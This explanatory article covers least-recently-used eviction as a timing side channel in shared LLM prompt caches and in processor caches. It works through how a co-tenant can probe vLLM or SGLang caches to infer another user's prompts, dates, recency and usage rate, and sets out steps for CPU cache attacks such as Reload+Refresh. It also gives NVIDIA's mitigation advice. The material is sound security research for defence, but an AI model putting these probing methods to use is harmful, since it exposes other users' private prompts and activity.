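# Least-recently-used eviction as a side channel in cached LLM inference, and eviction designs that reduce it

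## How LLM servers cache prompts and decide what to evict

A server for large language models (LLMs) runs a model on graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests from many people at once. Processing the prompt takes a good part of the computation for each answer, and prompts often begin with the same text. An application puts the same hidden instructions before every user's question, and each turn of a conversation repeats all the turns before it. Servers therefore keep the intermediate results of recent prompts in a cache and reuse them when a new prompt starts the same way. When the cache is full, most servers remove whatever has gone unused for longest, which is called the least recently used (LRU) rule.

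Reusing cached work makes an answer start sooner, and anyone who sends a prompt can measure the delay. When several tenants (users, accounts or applications that have no reason to trust one another) share a server, the delay one tenant sees may depend on what another recently sent. This is a side channel, which leaks information through a by-product of a system's work, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, rather than through its intended output. LRU eviction can reveal more, because an observer who knows the rule can draw conclusions from what has been evicted as well as from what is still cached.

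### Why a prefix can be reused

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. The time to first token (TTFT), measured from when the request is sent, grows with the amount of prefill the GPU has to do.

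For every token it reads or writes, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values. The keys determine how much weight the model gives that token when it processes later ones, and the values hold what the token then contributes. Lockwood (2026) explains in *What are KV caches really?* that no token depends on the tokens after it, so its keys and values never change once computed. Servers store them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to repeat all of prefill for each new token of the answer.

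A token's keys and values depend only on the token and the text before it, so a server can also reuse them across requests. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The two occurrences of "do" in "How do you do?" have different keys and values because different text precedes them. The words "I enjoy" have identical keys and values in "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging". A server that has answered the first of these two prompts can therefore reuse the stored results for "I enjoy" in the second and compute only the last word. This technique, called prefix caching, works only from the beginning of the prompt up to the first difference. If the first word differs, the server can reuse nothing, even if the next ten pages are the same.

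Prefix caching uses a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token, though the figure varies between models. At that rate, a 2,000-token prompt takes up about two gigabytes on a GPU that may have 80 and must also hold the model. A busy server runs out of room quickly, so it routinely evicts entries (removes them to free memory).

### Blocks, chains and trees

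The server must quickly find out how much of a new prompt it has already cached. vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source serving engines that most of the research targets, do this differently.

vLLM cuts the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and gives each full block a key made with a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint covers the tokens in the block and the fingerprint of the block before it. With $H$ for the hash function and $T_j$ for the tokens of block $j$, the keys are

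$$h_0 = H(T_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, T_j).$$

Each key therefore stands for the entire text up to the end of its block, and the blocks of a prompt form a prefix chain. vLLM looks up a new prompt's keys in order and stops at the first one it cannot find. The blocks before that point are hits, and the rest of the prompt goes through prefill. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, calculates the effect for a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. A prompt that departs from it at token 1,990 still reuses about 124 blocks, while one that departs at token 5 reuses none. vLLM caches only full blocks, according to its design document, *Automatic Prefix Caching*. In the document's example, blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The new prompt hits two blocks, or eight tokens, and the engine recomputes the other two shared tokens along with the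 rest.

SGLang keeps prompts in a radix tree, where each branch holds a sequence of tokens. Prompts that begin with the same tokens share a path from the root until they differ. Before prefill, SGLang finds the longest match for the new prompt in the tree and retrieves the stored keys and values for it. Addagada points out that matching in the tree can show an observer more precisely how much text two prompts share than matching in whole blocks does.

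Prefix reuse is more complicated in some newer models. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), which describes SGLang's current tree, distinguishes three kinds of layer. A full-attention layer can use the whole matched prefix. A sliding-window layer needs only the most recent part of it. A recurrent layer compresses the past into a single state, and the server can resume only at the exact point where it saved one. A model that mixes these layers can reuse a prefix only up to a point that works for all of them.

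### How large the difference in time is

Addagada measured the difference in TTFT between cache hits and misses for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, running under vLLM 0.26.0 on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. With a 2,119-token prefix, the TTFT was 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to compute the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. A cold request, which is meant to miss the cache, can hit an entry left by an earlier trial and hide the difference. Addagada therefore began every cold request with unique text and checked the server's counters, which showed a hit rate of 0.7% in the cold runs. Each condition had 50 requests in each of two separate batches, and the batches agreed to within about 1%.

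A shorter prefix narrows the gap because a hit saves less work. At 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 milliseconds without a cache hit and 38.7 with one. (The cached answer was slower than with the longer prefix, which reuse cannot explain, so differences of a few milliseconds between the two set-ups probably mean little.) The saving averages about 0.05 milliseconds per token, or less than a millisecond for a block of 16, so an observer who times one answer can detect a long cached text much more easily than a short one. These measurements come from timers inside the server. An observer across a network sees the same gap, but with network delays added to both times.

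The effect appears on more than one engine and more than one kind of chip. Addagada repeated the test with a smaller model on an Apple M4 computer, using the unrelated engine llama.cpp, and a 781-token prefix took 1,861 milliseconds uncached and 173 milliseconds cached.

### The LRU rule and its ordering property

When a full LRU cache has to store a new entry, it evicts the entry that was used least recently. The table shows an example with a cache that holds eight entries, which earlier requests have just filled with A, B, C, D, E, F, G and H, in that order. The right column lists the contents after each of the next five requests, with the entry that would be evicted next at the left end.

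| Request | Result | Evicts | Contents, oldest use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | A B C D E F G H |
| C | hit | nothing | A B D E F G H C |
| I | miss | A | B D E F G H C I |
| E | hit | nothing | B D F G H C I E |
| J | miss | B | D F G H C I E J |
| K | miss | D | F G H C I E J K |

C entered the cache before D, but D is evicted first because the request for C moved C to the most recently used end of the queue. Eviction order depends only on when each entry was last used.

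The cache always holds the eight most recently used entries. An entry therefore stays in the cache until requests since its last use have touched as many distinct entries as the cache holds, and the attacks rely on this property. For example, D was used once, and the requests after it used E, F, G, H, C, I, E again and J. Those are seven distinct entries, since the repeated E counts once, so D was still cached. K was the eighth, and the cache evicted D.

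If an entry has been evicted, every entry last used before it has been evicted too. This is because requests since the evicted entry's last use have touched at least eight distinct entries, and those requests also came after the last use of any older entry. In the last row of the table, an observer who learns that D is missing can infer that A and B are missing. Likewise, F is still present, so every entry used more recently than F is present. Checking one entry therefore gives evidence about many others, including entries that the observer could never name or request.

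An observer can check the cache only by sending a request, called a probe, which itself counts as a use and can change what is cached. Suppose that, after the last row, an observer probes D and then F. The probe for D misses, so the server computes D again and evicts F to make room for it. The probe for F then misses too, and the observer wrongly concludes that F was already gone before the first probe. If the observer probes F first, the probe for F hits and the probe for D misses, which correctly shows that only F was cached before the probes.

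### Eviction in vLLM and SGLang

Real servers don't follow the least-recently-used rule exactly. Most importantly, neither engine evicts cached data that a running request still needs.

vLLM counts, for every block, how many running requests are using it. When the count falls to zero, the block joins a queue of free blocks but keeps its contents, so a later prompt can still hit it. A hit takes the block out of the queue again. Whenever a request needs space, for its prompt or for an answer that keeps growing, vLLM's code takes blocks from the head of the queue, and if one of these still holds a cached prefix, that prefix is lost at this moment. Nothing leaves the cache until another request needs the room.

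When a request ends, vLLM appends its cached blocks to the back of the queue in reverse order, so it evicts the end of a prompt before the start. Recency alone cannot rank these blocks because they all became free together. According to vLLM's design document, the last block is less likely to be reused because it represents the longest stretch of text, which few other prompts will match in full. Losing the first block would also make all the later ones useless, because the blocks are chained. An old prompt therefore loses its last blocks first, and for a while a probe for it may get a partial hit. Blocks that never filled up, and so never entered the cache, go to the front of the queue.

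The same document follows a pool of ten blocks through three requests. After the first two end, the queue from head to tail is 7, 8, 9, 4, 3, 2, 6, 5, 1, 0. Blocks 0 to 3 hold the first request's text in order, and the second request shared blocks 0 and 1. The third request needs eight blocks and begins with the same text as blocks 0, 1 and 2. vLLM first removes these three from the queue so that they can't be evicted, then takes the other five from the head (7, 8, 9, 4 and 3). Of those five, only block 3 held cached text, which is lost from the cache.

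The ordering property needs two adjustments. For eviction, the server counts a block's last use as the end of the last request that used it, so a long answer makes its prompt count as more recently used. The room for idle entries also varies with the running requests, so it is not a fixed number like the eight in the example. The comparison between a younger and an older entry still holds because it depends only on the order in which the server evicts entries.

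SGLang's *Radix Cache Eviction Policies* states that SGLang evicts only leaves of the tree that no running request is using. Once a leaf is evicted, its parent may become a leaf, so SGLang also removes an old prompt from its end towards its beginning. Text that several prompts share stays until every branch below it has been evicted. Eviction was apparently cruder in the version that Wu and colleagues attacked. They describe a server that, once full, dropped everything outside the current batch of requests at once. An observer could infer from this that memory had run out, but could not infer any order among the idle entries.

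### The other policies on offer

LRU is the default in both engines. SGLang lets the operator choose another policy at start-up, and every alternative uses LRU to break ties.

| SGLang policy | What it evicts first |
|---|---|
| `lru` (default) | the prefix unused for longest |
| `lfu` | the prefix with the fewest hits |
| `slru` | prefixes that have not yet reached a set number of hits, two by default |
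| `priority` | the prefix that belongs to the request with the lowest priority |
| `tlru` | the part of a conversation's tail that its next turn can do without and still meet a target for TTFT |

The code includes three more policies for experiments (`fifo`, `mru` and `filo`), but users cannot select them from the command line. With a separate option, an application labels its requests with a session number, and SGLang preferentially evicts entries that no open session refers to. LMSYS tested this option on software-engineering tasks and recorded a TTFT 2.9% to 16.6% lower than with the ordinary cache under LRU, but the two setups differed in cache implementation as well as eviction policy.

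vLLM offers no such choice for GPU memory. Its vLLM block pool takes no policy setting, and the few exceptions to LRU are internal, for example that blocks with a copy elsewhere can go first. An operator who adds a second tier of cache in the computer's main memory does get a choice there. vLLM's *KV Offloading Usage Guide* lists `lru` as the default, `arc` (adaptive replacement, which weighs how often a program uses an entry as well as how recently) as the built-in alternative, and a slot for the operator's own policy. An extra tier also changes what a probe can find out. A prefix that has left the GPU may come back from main memory, which is usually quicker than computing it again, so an eviction from the GPU need not look like a full miss.

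The documentation presents all these options as ways to raise the hit rate or shorten delays. None of the built-in policies evicts entries at random.

### What the observer can do

The attacker in this research is weak. Wu and colleagues' attacker is an ordinary user who reaches the server only through its public interface and knows its default policies and how it splits text into tokens, both of which are usually public. Addagada's attacker can send any request and time the first token to the millisecond, but cannot read the GPU's memory, send requests in another tenant's name or see how long other tenants wait. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, allow the attacker a few ordinary accounts within the provider's rate limits. Their attacker sees only its own requests and their usage and billing data, and neither controls nor knows the rest of the traffic.

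An observer with these powers can use a basic test, which is to send a text and judge from the delay whether the server already had it. The observer must supply the text, which is easier if they already know part of it. Addagada estimates that an unknown block of 16 tokens has about $10^{83}$ possible contents, far too many to try. If the prompt follows a known form and only an eight-digit account number is missing, there are $10^8$ possibilities, and checking one particular number takes a single request.

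This move needs a cache that tenants share, and many services restrict sharing. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers commonly limit reuse to one organisation, workspace or account. vLLM accepts a cache salt, a value mixed into the block keys so that only requests with the same value can reuse an entry. But the entries of tenants with different salts still share one pool of blocks and one eviction queue.

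## What an LRU cache reveals about recent use: a travel-assistant example

NVIDIA's 2025 developer post *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* uses a travel assistant to show how users who share a cache can learn about one another. The application builds each prompt from its own instructions, the user's request, the current date, and a list of events at the destination, in that order. The instructions are 30 tokens long and the same for every user.

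User A asks, "Build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August." User B wants to know what other people are planning, so B sends variations of this sentence and times the answers. A request for Orlando in June gets a faster answer than one for Atlanta in June, because the server has already processed the words up to "Orlando" for A. A request for Orlando in August gets an even faster answer because it matches A's whole sentence, so B learns that someone has already sent it.

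Partial matches make the search much shorter. With 50 destinations and 12 months there are 600 possible requests, but if B can detect a match that ends after the city, B needs at most 50 probes to find the city and 12 more to find the month. NVIDIA's example leaves out the fact that B's probes also fill the cache. Once B has asked about Orlando in June, a request for Orlando in July reuses everything up to the word "in", whether or not A ever asked about Orlando, so B learns about A only from text that B has not sent before.

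The example also treats the cache as matching word by word, a simplification that NVIDIA acknowledges. With vLLM's 16-token blocks, the second block would end two tokens into the request. The request has only about ten tokens, so the third block would contain the rest of it and the start of the date line, and B would have to guess both to get a hit. At the rate Addagada measured, that hit would save less than a millisecond. A prompt this short is therefore a poor target, and B could much more easily detect a long text that B already has, such as a contract or a published report.

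### The date, and who sent the request

B can also test for text that the application added. In NVIDIA's example, B types the date line as part of the request, once with February 28th and once with March 1st. If only the second version hits the cache, A's request was sent on March 1st. The application still appends the real date after B's text, but this doesn't affect the test because the match with A's prompt comes earlier. If the application closes the user's part with a tag that users cannot type, B's text stops matching at that tag. The same method works for documents and tool results that the application fetched for A, even ones B has no permission to see, provided B can guess their wording and everything before them.

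B still doesn't know who A is. Lauinger, Laoutaris and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks in Named Data Networking* (2012), discuss the same problem for a proposed kind of internet in which every router keeps copies of what passes through it. They distinguish detecting that a sensitive item is in the cache from working out which user requested it. Identifying the user usually requires outside knowledge, but less of it when fewer people share the cache or request the item. In their example, a purchase from a popular web shop points to one person if it happens at night and only one house in the neighbourhood has its lights on.

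Probing for text can be useful even when the text is public. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Isonomy* that a hit on a published system prompt shows that someone used the application and when, so an observer can monitor a user's activity or estimate how widely people use a product.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, analysed traffic at Alibaba's cloud and found that cache hits across users were extremely rare, apparently because users write their own system prompts. In the API traffic, however, a user is a business that calls the model from its own program. All the customers of one travel company would probably count as a single user, so the finding offers limited reassurance about the travel assistant.

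### How recently: the eviction age

So far, B has learned only that someone sent the text at some point. NVIDIA notes in a post that an observer who knows the server uses LRU eviction could deduce how recently or how often others use a prompt. The post gives no calculation, but one is fairly simple because LRU evicts entries in order of last use, oldest first.

Suppose a server has a pool of 40,000 blocks, and its tenants together write 100 new blocks a second. A block that nobody uses again moves 100 places closer to eviction every second, so it survives for

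$$T = \frac{40{,}000}{100} = 400 \text{ seconds}.$$

The eviction age here is 400 seconds, so a hit means someone used the text in the last 400 seconds, and a miss means nobody did. If a probe hits at 12:00, the last use was after 11:53:20.

With an eviction age this short, B learns almost nothing more from the date in the prompt, except just after midnight. The date would matter on a quiet server or one with a large second tier of cache, where entries last for days. An application that appended the time to the minute would leak far more, because B could try each of the seven or eight minutes that fall within the last 400 seconds and find the one in which A sent the request.

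The eviction age changes with the load. If tenants write twice as fast, it falls to 200 seconds. It also falls if tenants keep reusing part of the pool. For example, if 10,000 blocks hold popular prompts in constant use, the other 30,000 are replaced at 100 a second, and an idle block lasts 300 seconds. Blocks held by running requests also lower the eviction age in this way.

The operator can read the eviction age off a gauge. vLLM's *Add KV cache residency metrics* introduced a record of how long blocks sat idle before eviction, taken from a 1% sample. B has to measure it from outside, using markers, which are entries that B writes only to see when they disappear. B could send ten random texts at once and then request a different one each minute. If the sixth still hits and the seventh misses, the eviction age is between six and seven minutes. B can't simply request the same marker every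 minute, because each request would renew it. (The result also depends on how much the other tenants write, which is a leak in its own right.)

### How often: the share of probes that hit

A single probe shows whether anyone used the text within the last 400 seconds. By repeating it, B can estimate how often people use the text. Let $r$ be the average number of uses per second by everyone except B. If these uses come at random, independently and at a steady average rate, the chance that none falls within a period $T$ is $e^{-rT}$. A probe hits if there was at least one, so the probability of a hit is

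$$p = 1 - e^{-rT}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}.$$

If 80% of B's probes hit, someone uses the text at a rate of $-\ln(0.2)/(400\text{ seconds}) \approx 0.00402$ uses per second, or about once every 249 seconds. The table gives other values for the same eviction age.

| Share of probes that hit | Average time between uses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 seconds (just over an hour) |
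| 50% | 577 seconds |
| 80% | 249 seconds |
| 95% | 134 seconds |
| 99% | 87 seconds |

The method works best for texts that people use about once per eviction age. For very popular texts, nearly every probe hits, so B can't tell one use per minute from ten uses per minute.

B also needs many probes. If 16 out of 20 hit, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of hits is 58% to 92%, which corresponds to a range from one use every 460 seconds to one every 160. With 80 hits out of 100, the range narrows to one use every 320 seconds to one every 200. But the probes must be at least 400 seconds apart, as the next part explains, so 100 of them take more than eleven hours. Few servers have a steady load for that long, and the eviction age changes with the load.

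The formula comes from research on web caches. Che, Wang and Tung (2001), in *Analysis and Design of Hierarchical Web Caching Systems*, called $T$ the characteristic time of a cache. They assumed that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), that each request picks its document independently with fixed probabilities, and that all documents are the same size. For a cache that holds $C$ documents, with $r_i$ the request rate of document $i$, $T$ is then roughly the solution of

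$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-r_i T}\right) = C.$$

The left side is the expected number of different documents that users request within a time $T$. The time until an idle document leaves the cache varies, since it depends on what others request. The approximation treats this time as constant and, in the simpler version used here, the same for every document.

Fricker, Robert and Roberts (2012), in *A versatile and accurate approximation for LRU cache performance*, compared this approximation with simulations of 10,000 objects and found no difference that would matter in practice. Even with only 100 objects and very uneven popularity, the error was slight and visible only for the most popular object. They argue that the approximation is accurate because the number of different objects requested in a given time is a sum of many independent events, so it stays close to its average. They consider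 the independence assumption reasonable when requests come from a large population and popularity changes slowly compared with the cache's contents.

Requests to LLM servers are less independent than this, because people return to a conversation several times in quick succession and then stop. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one chat service, a server that dropped entries after one idle minute would keep only 22% of the hits within conversations, while one that waited five minutes would keep 73%. About half of these hits therefore came between one and five minutes after the previous use.

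Clustering like this can make B badly underestimate how often a text is used. Suppose someone uses a text ten times in one minute, every 40 minutes. That averages one use every 240 seconds, and with random arrivals about 81% of probes would hit. But the text is in the cache for only about 460 of every 2,400 seconds, so only 19% of probes hit, and B's formula gives one use every 31 minutes. B has more or less counted bursts instead of individual uses. Regular use makes B overestimate the rate. If a program sends the text exactly every 300 seconds, every probe hits, whereas random arrivals at the same average rate would give 74%. The recency reading requires a good estimate of the eviction age but none of these assumptions about arrivals.

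### Why probing disturbs the cache

A probe counts as a use, so it renews the entry if it hits and stores a new one if it misses. Either way, B's probe leaves the text in the cache, so another probe soon afterwards hits regardless of what anyone else has done. Sun and Xiao call this cache pollution.

Suppose B probes at 12:00 and misses. A second probe at 12:05 would hit the copy left by the first probe and reveal nothing about other users. If nobody else uses the text, that copy disappears at 12:06:40, so a hit at 12:07 means someone else has used it since the first probe. If B probed every five minutes, each probe would renew the copy. Every probe after the first would hit, and B would conclude that a text nobody else uses is very popular.

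B therefore has to wait longer than the eviction age between probes, with a margin in case the load falls and entries last longer. To check that it has waited long enough, B can write a marker immediately after each probe and look for it before the next. If the marker is gone, B's older copy of the text must be gone too, unless someone else renewed it. Instead of waiting, B could force the text out by filling the pool with new text, but here that could take up to 40,000 blocks, or 640,000 tokens, for each further probe.

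Sending many probes at once does not solve the problem. Sun and Xiao sent eight probes from new accounts for a text that was not in the cache, and all eight arrived within about 5 to 14 milliseconds. Their cluster ran several instances (copies) of the model, each with its own cache. In at least 99.6% of trials, only one probe on each instance had to compute the text. The engine registers blocks as soon as it schedules a request, so the text was already in the cache for the other probes. The router also tended to send later probes to the instance that had received the first. With four instances, the eight probes reached between two and three instances on average, so B would get two or three independent measurements before having to wait.

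A long text lets B check more often. Suppose B has a 6,000-token document and wants to know when someone else uses it. B probes for the first 2,000 tokens at 12:00, the first 4,000 at 12:02 and the whole document at 12:04. Each probe includes 2,000 tokens that B has not sent before, which can hit only if someone else has used the document. If the first probe misses and the second hits on its new tokens, someone used the document between 12:00 and 12:02. This works because a probe for the start of a text neither stores nor renews the blocks after it.

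B's probes also look like ordinary use to other observers, so two people monitoring the same text may each mistake the other for a victim. *HijackKV* (2026), which describes a different attack on shared caches, recommends a small probing budget because probes may insert, refresh or evict entries, changing the state the attacker is trying to read.

### Noise in the timing

All of this assumes that B can tell a hit from a miss. NVIDIA lists three things that make this harder. Network delay varies for reasons unrelated to the cache. Servers process requests in batches, so a request may wait for its batch to fill. Applications may also call outside tools while handling a prompt, which adds a varying delay. NVIDIA expects the clearest signals from short prompts without tool calls and from servers with little traffic. Short prompts do bring less noise, but a hit also saves less time on them, so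 B has a smaller difference to detect.

Sun and Xiao tested probes on a busy cluster and scored them by their advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. A single probe had an advantage of 0.41 to 0.49 for a shared text of 7,168 tokens. For one of 2,048 tokens, a simple cut-off on the response time did no better than guessing. Addagada found a difference of more than 100 milliseconds for a prefix of about that length on an otherwise idle server, so load alone can hide the timing difference.

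Averaging helps if the probes don't disturb one another. When Sun and Xiao combined 32 probes, each for a different text, the advantage for the longer texts rose to between 0.91 and 0.97. For a single text, B would have to spread 32 probes over about three and a half hours, during which other people's use may change. Errors also bias the frequency estimate. If B misreads 10% of hits and 10% of misses, B measures a true hit rate of 80% as 74%, and the estimated time between uses rises from 249 seconds to 297.

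### NVIDIA's advice on ordering a prompt

NVIDIA's main recommendation is to change the order in which the application puts the prompt together:

1. the system prompt
2. an identifier that is unique to the user or session
3. context from tools, plug-ins or databases
4. the user's request, after the application has checked it

Reuse stops at the first difference, so nothing after the identifier can match another user's prompt. Because users of the travel assistant can't put text before their own identifier, B can no longer test for A's destination, the date or the list of events. An attacker who can send complete prompts directly to the model could still copy A's identifier. NVIDIA therefore wants the identifier to be hard to guess, changed from time to time, and free of personal information.

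The system prompt is still shared, so another tenant on the same server who knows the travel assistant's instructions can still find out whether anyone used the assistant in the last 400 seconds, and can estimate how often it is used. The new order also reduces cache reuse. If many users ask about the same long document, the server has to process it separately for each of them, and again whenever an identifier changes. The travel assistant would lose little reuse, because its 30 tokens of instructions are the only text common to all users.

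For sensitive applications, NVIDIA suggests separate caches or cache keys for each tenant, or no prefix caching at all. It also advises operators to limit request rates and watch for long series of nearly identical prompts. These measures could expose someone who works through 600 combinations of city and month, but someone who checks one known text every seven minutes would be much harder to notice, because an ordinary user might send requests about that often.

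## Reading LRU state in processor caches

In the travel-assistant example, B learned about a text by checking whether it was cached. An observer can also learn from the order in which a cache will evict its entries. *Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States* (Xiong and Szefer, 2019) gave the first detailed demonstration of this, using processors, whose small built-in caches use LRU or something close to it.

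### Sets, ways and the older attacks

A processor's caches hold copies of recently used memory in 64-byte lines. Each cache is divided into sets, and each set has a fixed number of places for lines, called ways. Part of a line's address determines its set, but the line can occupy any way in that set. The processors that Xiong and Szefer tested have a 32-kilobyte first-level (L1) cache for each core, with 64 sets of eight ways. A new line that arrives in a full set evicts one of the eight lines there and does not affect the other 63 sets.

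Programs on the same core share its L1 cache, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache, so one program's reads can affect the speed of another's. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga et al., 2026), a survey of 83 attack papers, dates the two best-known ways of exploiting this to 2005 and 2014. In Prime+Probe, the older one, the attacker fills a set with their own lines, waits, and reads them again. A slow read means another program has brought a line into the set. Flush+Reload needs memory that both programs can read, such as a shared library. The attacker removes a line of this memory from the cache, waits, and times a read of it. A fast read means the other program has used the line.

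Both methods depend on a cache miss by the victim, which has to fetch its line again after the attacker evicts it. Several detection tools therefore count a program's cache misses and raise an alarm when there are too many.

### The LRU channel in one small set

Xiong and Szefer's method works even if every access the victim makes is a cache hit. They describe it as a covert channel, in which a sender and a receiver cooperate to pass bits through the cache. If a program's reads depend on a secret, the program becomes an unintentional sender, and the channel becomes a side channel.

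This example uses a set with four ways. The receiver can read lines 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sender can read line S, and the two share no memory. All five lines map to the same set, which currently holds 0, 1, 2 and S. The table lists the set's contents, with the next line to be evicted on the left.

| Step | If the sender reads S | If the sender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 1 2 S | 0 1 2 S |
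| Receiver reads 0 and 1 | 2 S 0 1 | 2 S 0 1 |
| Sender's turn | 2 0 1 S | 2 S 0 1 |
| Receiver reads 2 | 0 1 S 2 | S 0 1 2 |
| Receiver reads 3, which misses | 1 S 2 3 (evicts 0) | 0 1 2 3 (evicts S) |
| Receiver times a read of 0 | slow | fast |

The sender's read of S is a hit, so the set still holds the same four lines. But the read moves S to the back of the eviction order, so the receiver's next miss evicts line 0 instead of S. The important result for LLM servers is that a hit changes what the cache evicts next, even though it leaves the contents unchanged. An observer who forces an eviction can find out which entry was lost.

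The receiver gets only one bit per round because its own reads rearrange the set. Under exact LRU, those reads also evict S before the sender's next turn unless the sender reads it again in the meantime, so the sender avoids misses only by reading S more often than the receiver completes a round.

If the two programs share memory, the sender can use line 0 itself. The receiver reads lines 0 to 3, the sender reads line 0 or does nothing, and the receiver reads a fifth line and then times a read of line 0. If the sender read line 0, the set evicts line 1 and the timed read is fast. Otherwise the set evicts line 0 and the timed read is slow. This version is less noisy than the one without shared memory, where any program that uses the set can push out line 0 and be mistaken for the sender.

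### Results on Intel and AMD processors

An L1 hit takes 4 or 5 processor cycles, and fetching the line from the second-level cache takes 12 on the Intel processors and 17 on the AMD one. The difference is roughly 2 to 5 nanoseconds, too small for the processor's timer to detect when timing a single read. The receiver instead times a chain of eight reads, each of which supplies the address of the next. The first seven always hit, so the receiver can tell from the total time whether the eighth did.

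Processors also rarely keep an exact LRU order, because the circuitry would be slow and large. They use approximations called pseudo-LRU. A common one arranges the ways as the leaves of a binary tree, with one bit at each fork pointing to the half used less recently. This scheme doesn't always evict the least recently used line. In Xiong and Szefer's simulation of an eight-way set in a random starting state, reading nine lines in order evicted the first of them in only 50.4% of runs. After three passes in the same order, the rate was 99.2%. For the read sequence used in the version without shared memory, the rate settled at about 62%, so the receiver misses some of the sender's signals.

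Xiong and Szefer tested two Intel Xeon processors and an AMD EPYC processor in Amazon's cloud. The sender and receiver shared a core, either running at the same time (hyper-threading) or taking turns.

| Setting | Shared memory | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time | yes | about 500 kbit/s | about 20 kbit/s |
| Same time | no | about 500 kbit/s | about 20 kbit/s |
| Taking turns | yes | about 2 bit/s | about 0.2 bit/s |
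| Taking turns | no | no signal | no signal |

The highest rate was about 600 kbit/s for a single set. AMD's coarser timer accounts for much of the difference between the makers. AMD's L1 design also limited the shared-memory version to threads of one program. The rates drop sharply when the programs take turns, because the receiver sees the sender's effect only once per turn and other programs may use the set in between.

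*Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States in Commercial Processors and Secure Caches* (Xiong, Katzenbeisser and Szefer, 2021), the extended version of the work, reports error rates below 5% for the shared-memory version on one of the Intel processors, at the best sampling interval. These rates are for a sender that deliberately transmits and repeats each bit for thousands of cycles, whereas a victim may read a line only once. Fayolle and colleagues also warn that comparing raw bandwidths from papers with different set-ups is "at best meaningless", so the 600 kbit/s figure shows little more than that the channel works well under good conditions.

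Counting cache misses is a poor defence against the LRU channel. On one Intel processor, the sender in the version without shared memory missed L1 on 0.03% of its reads, the same share as when it ran beside an ordinary compiler. Under Flush+Reload the share was 0.07%. Protecting the victim's lines from eviction wasn't enough either. Xiong and Szefer simulated a cache that locks chosen lines in place, and the channel still worked because reading a locked line changed the LRU order of the others. The channel stopped when they also froze that order.

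### Reload+Refresh

In *RELOAD+REFRESH*, from about the same time, Briongos, Malagón and colleagues (2019) used the effect of a hit to spy on victims that don't cooperate. They targeted the last-level cache, so the attacker and victim can run on different cores. Intel doesn't document how this cache evicts lines, so they first worked out the rule on five processors, one from each of the fourth to eighth generations. Each line has an age from 0 to 3. On the newer processors, a line enters at age 2, and each hit lowers its age by one. A miss evicts the oldest line, or the first in a fixed order if several are tied. This rule correctly predicted more than 98% of evictions.

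The attack requires memory shared with the victim, and repeats five steps:

1. The attacker loads the target line and then fills the rest of the set with other lines, so that the target is next to be evicted.
2. The attacker waits. If the victim reads the target, the read hits and makes the target younger, and one of the attacker's lines becomes next in turn.
3. The attacker reads one more line to force an eviction.
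4. The attacker times a read of the target, which is fast only if the victim used it.
5. The attacker restores the original order.

If the victim uses the target, the access hits in the cache. If not, the set evicts the target in step 3, but step 4 reloads it, usually before the victim needs it. The victim therefore has almost no extra misses.

Briongos and colleagues tested the attack on an old implementation of the AES cipher that was already known to leak. To recover each four-byte part of the key, they needed 110,000 observations on average, compared with 108,000 for Flush+Reload and 220,000 for Prime+Probe. The victim's cache misses looked the same as with no attack. Against an implementation of RSA, another cipher, the attack detected 94.9% of the multiplications that reveal the key, compared with 97.25% for Flush+Reload. About 39% of the detections were false with either method. The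 attack's extra steps lengthen each observation to about 1,520 cycles, compared with 260 for Flush+Reload. The attack relies on predicting exactly which line the cache will evict, which is possible because the eviction rule contains no randomness.

### How LRU compares with other rules

An attack on one eviction rule shows that it leaks, but not whether another rule would leak less. *Security Analysis of Cache Replacement Policies* (Cañones, Köpf and Reineke, 2017) compares LRU with tree-based pseudo-LRU and with FIFO (first in, first out), which evicts the line that entered the set first, however often programs have used it since.

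They measured two quantities. The absorbed information is the number of different states in which a victim's program can leave a set. The extractable information is the largest number $n$ of different outcomes that an attacker can distinguish by reading lines and noting hits and misses, where each read may depend on the earlier results. If the most likely secret has probability $p_{\max}$ before the attack, then

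$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le n \cdot p_{\max}.$$

Their formulas give these values for a four-way set:

| | LRU | FIFO | Pseudo-LRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a program can leave if it uses four lines, all already in the set | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Limit on outcomes if the attacker can read the victim's lines | 16 | 120 | grows with the number of lines the victim uses |
| Limit on outcomes if the attacker can read only their own lines | 5 | 5 | 9 |

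The first row shows the weakness that Xiong and Szefer exploited. Hits reorder the lines in an LRU set, so the four lines can end up in any of 24 orders. Under FIFO, hits don't change the order, so a program whose lines are all cached doesn't affect it.

This advantage disappears when the program needs more memory. With eight lines competing for four ways, all three rules allow 1,680 states, and the attacker's own reads limit what it can learn. Under LRU, every line the attacker reads moves to the front. After the attacker reads four different lines, the set holds only those four in a known order, and no evidence of the victim remains. Each of the four reads shows only a hit or a miss, so the attacker can distinguish at most $2^4 = 16$ outcomes. Under FIFO, a read that hits leaves the evidence intact, so the attacker can keep reading and distinguish up to 120 outcomes.

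Cañones and colleagues conclude that LRU is generally the most secure of the three policies, that FIFO can be better for programs with small memory needs, and that pseudo-LRU is generally the worst. Their model assumes that the attacker has perfect timing measurements but can observe the state the victim leaves only once. If the victim repeats the same reads, the attacker can observe that state many times, so the fact that LRU erases evidence would help less.

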